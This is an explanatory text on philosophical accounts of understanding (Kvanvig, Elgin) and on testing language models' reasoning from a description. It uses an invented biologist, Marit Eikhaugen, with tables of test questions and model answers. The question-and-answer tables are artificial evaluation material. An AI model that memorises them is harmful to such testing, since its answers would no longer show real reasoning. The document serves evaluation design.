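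Catherine Elgin argues in *Understanding and the Facts* (2007) and *True Enough* (2017) that an account can convey understanding even if some of its central claims are false. Physicists explain the behaviour of real gases with an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the model isolates features that matter in real gases under many conditions. Copernicus wrongly thought that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but he understood the solar system better than people who put the Earth at its centre. Elgin calls such useful falsehoods felicitous. An account that contains them must still fit the evidence, so it doesn't convey understanding just because its parts agree with each other.

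A defender of Kvanvig can reply that physicists believe that real gases behave roughly as if they were ideal, which is true, rather than that ideal gases exist. Copernicus is harder to explain away because he did believe in the circles, though one could say that his central claim was only that the Earth goes around the sun.

The two views lead to the same judgment of most wrong biographies but to different judgments of simplified ones. The table assumes that Eikhaugen's main achievement was the first survey of a coral reef that fishermen already knew about.

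| Error in the biography | Kvanvig's view | Elgin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1946 instead of 1948 | Peripheral, so understanding can survive | True enough for most purposes |
| Spent her career on herring | Central and false, so no understanding of her career | Misleading about her career, so not a felicitous falsehood |
| Discovered the reef | Central and false, unless the writer grasps the truth behind it | Can convey understanding if it draws attention to what her survey revealed |

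Neither philosopher gave these verdicts, and a follower of either might reach different ones. Whether an error is peripheral also depends on the question being asked. A wrong birth year hardly matters to an account of Eikhaugen's research, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether she was old enough to vote in a particular election.

The size of the error also matters because a large error is more likely to conflict with other dates in the biography. If a model gives her birth year as 1968 and the year of her doctorate as 1979, she would have been about 11 when she received it. Either date alone might be a simple factual error, but giving both in the same biography is evidence of poor understanding. A birth year of 1946 would not be such evidence, because it is compatible with a doctorate in 1979.

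### Questions about one description

To test whether a model can use a description, a tester can put the description in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to remember anything. The questions should ask what follows from the description, what contradicts it, and what would change if one of its facts were different. Take this invented text:

> Marit Eikhaugen (born 1948) took her doctorate in Gothenburg in 1979. In 1998 she surveyed a cold-water coral reef off Norway and found that trawlers had broken a third of it. The broken parts had stood 1.5 metres high. She argued that they would take 300 years to regrow, because the corals grow only about 5 millimetres a year. With this argument, she persuaded the government to close the reef to trawlers in 2000.

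| Kind of question | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What follows | How old was she when she took her doctorate? | 30 or 31 |
| What follows | How much height could the broken parts regain between 2000 and 2100? | About 50 centimetres, a third of what they lost |
| What contradicts it | Could a diver have found them fully regrown in 2020? | No, they could have regained only about 10 centimetres |
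| What contradicts it | Could she have lived in Oslo in 1990? | Yes, nothing in the text rules it out |
| What would change | What if the corals grew 10 centimetres a year? | Regrowth would take 15 years, so her case for closing the reef would be much weaker, but the damage she found would be the same |
| What would change | What if she had taken her doctorate in Bergen? | Nothing about the reef or its closure |

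The age question needs only subtraction. The question about faster growth reveals more, because the model has to see that the slow growth led to her argument and that the argument led to the closure. The questions about Oslo and Bergen are controls. Without them, a model could do well by finding a contradiction in every claim and a consequence in every change. Beger and colleagues had to allow for this in their test, where a program that always answered "invalid" would have passed the judging task on 19% of the puzzles.

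A tester should change the numbers, the order of the sentences and the subject's profession, and ask the questions again, because a model that answers correctly once may fail on a new version. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 20 puzzles, but failed at least one of ten new versions of 15 of them. Asking about conflicting claims in separate chats also helps, because a model may choose Gothenburg over Bergen when given both, but confirm each of them when given only one.

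Fluent writing alone doesn't show that a model can draw these conclusions from this kind of text, but passing the test does. Passing isn't evidence that the model learned anything about Eikhaugen in training, because the prompt supplied every fact. She doesn't exist, and the right answers would be the same if she did. For the same reason, the test can't show that a description is true. If the text said that she had studied herring, a model could still work out all the consequences correctly. On Kvanvig's view, it would understand the text but not her career.

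When the subject is a real person, the tester can remove the description and have the model answer the same questions from memory. A right answer would require the model both to recall the facts and to use them. A wrong answer could come from a failure at either step, so the tester should also ask for each fact separately. If the model gives the growth rate and the height correctly but answers that the reef could recover in 20 years, it has failed to use the facts it recalled.

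The tester also tells the model what to look for, unlike someone who simply asks for a biography. GPT-4o didn't recognise that its words failed to rhyme until someone asked. Similarly, a model that rejects a doctorate at age 11 when asked about it may still write a biography that contains one. The tester should therefore also ask for the biography without this hint and check it for dates that can't all be true.
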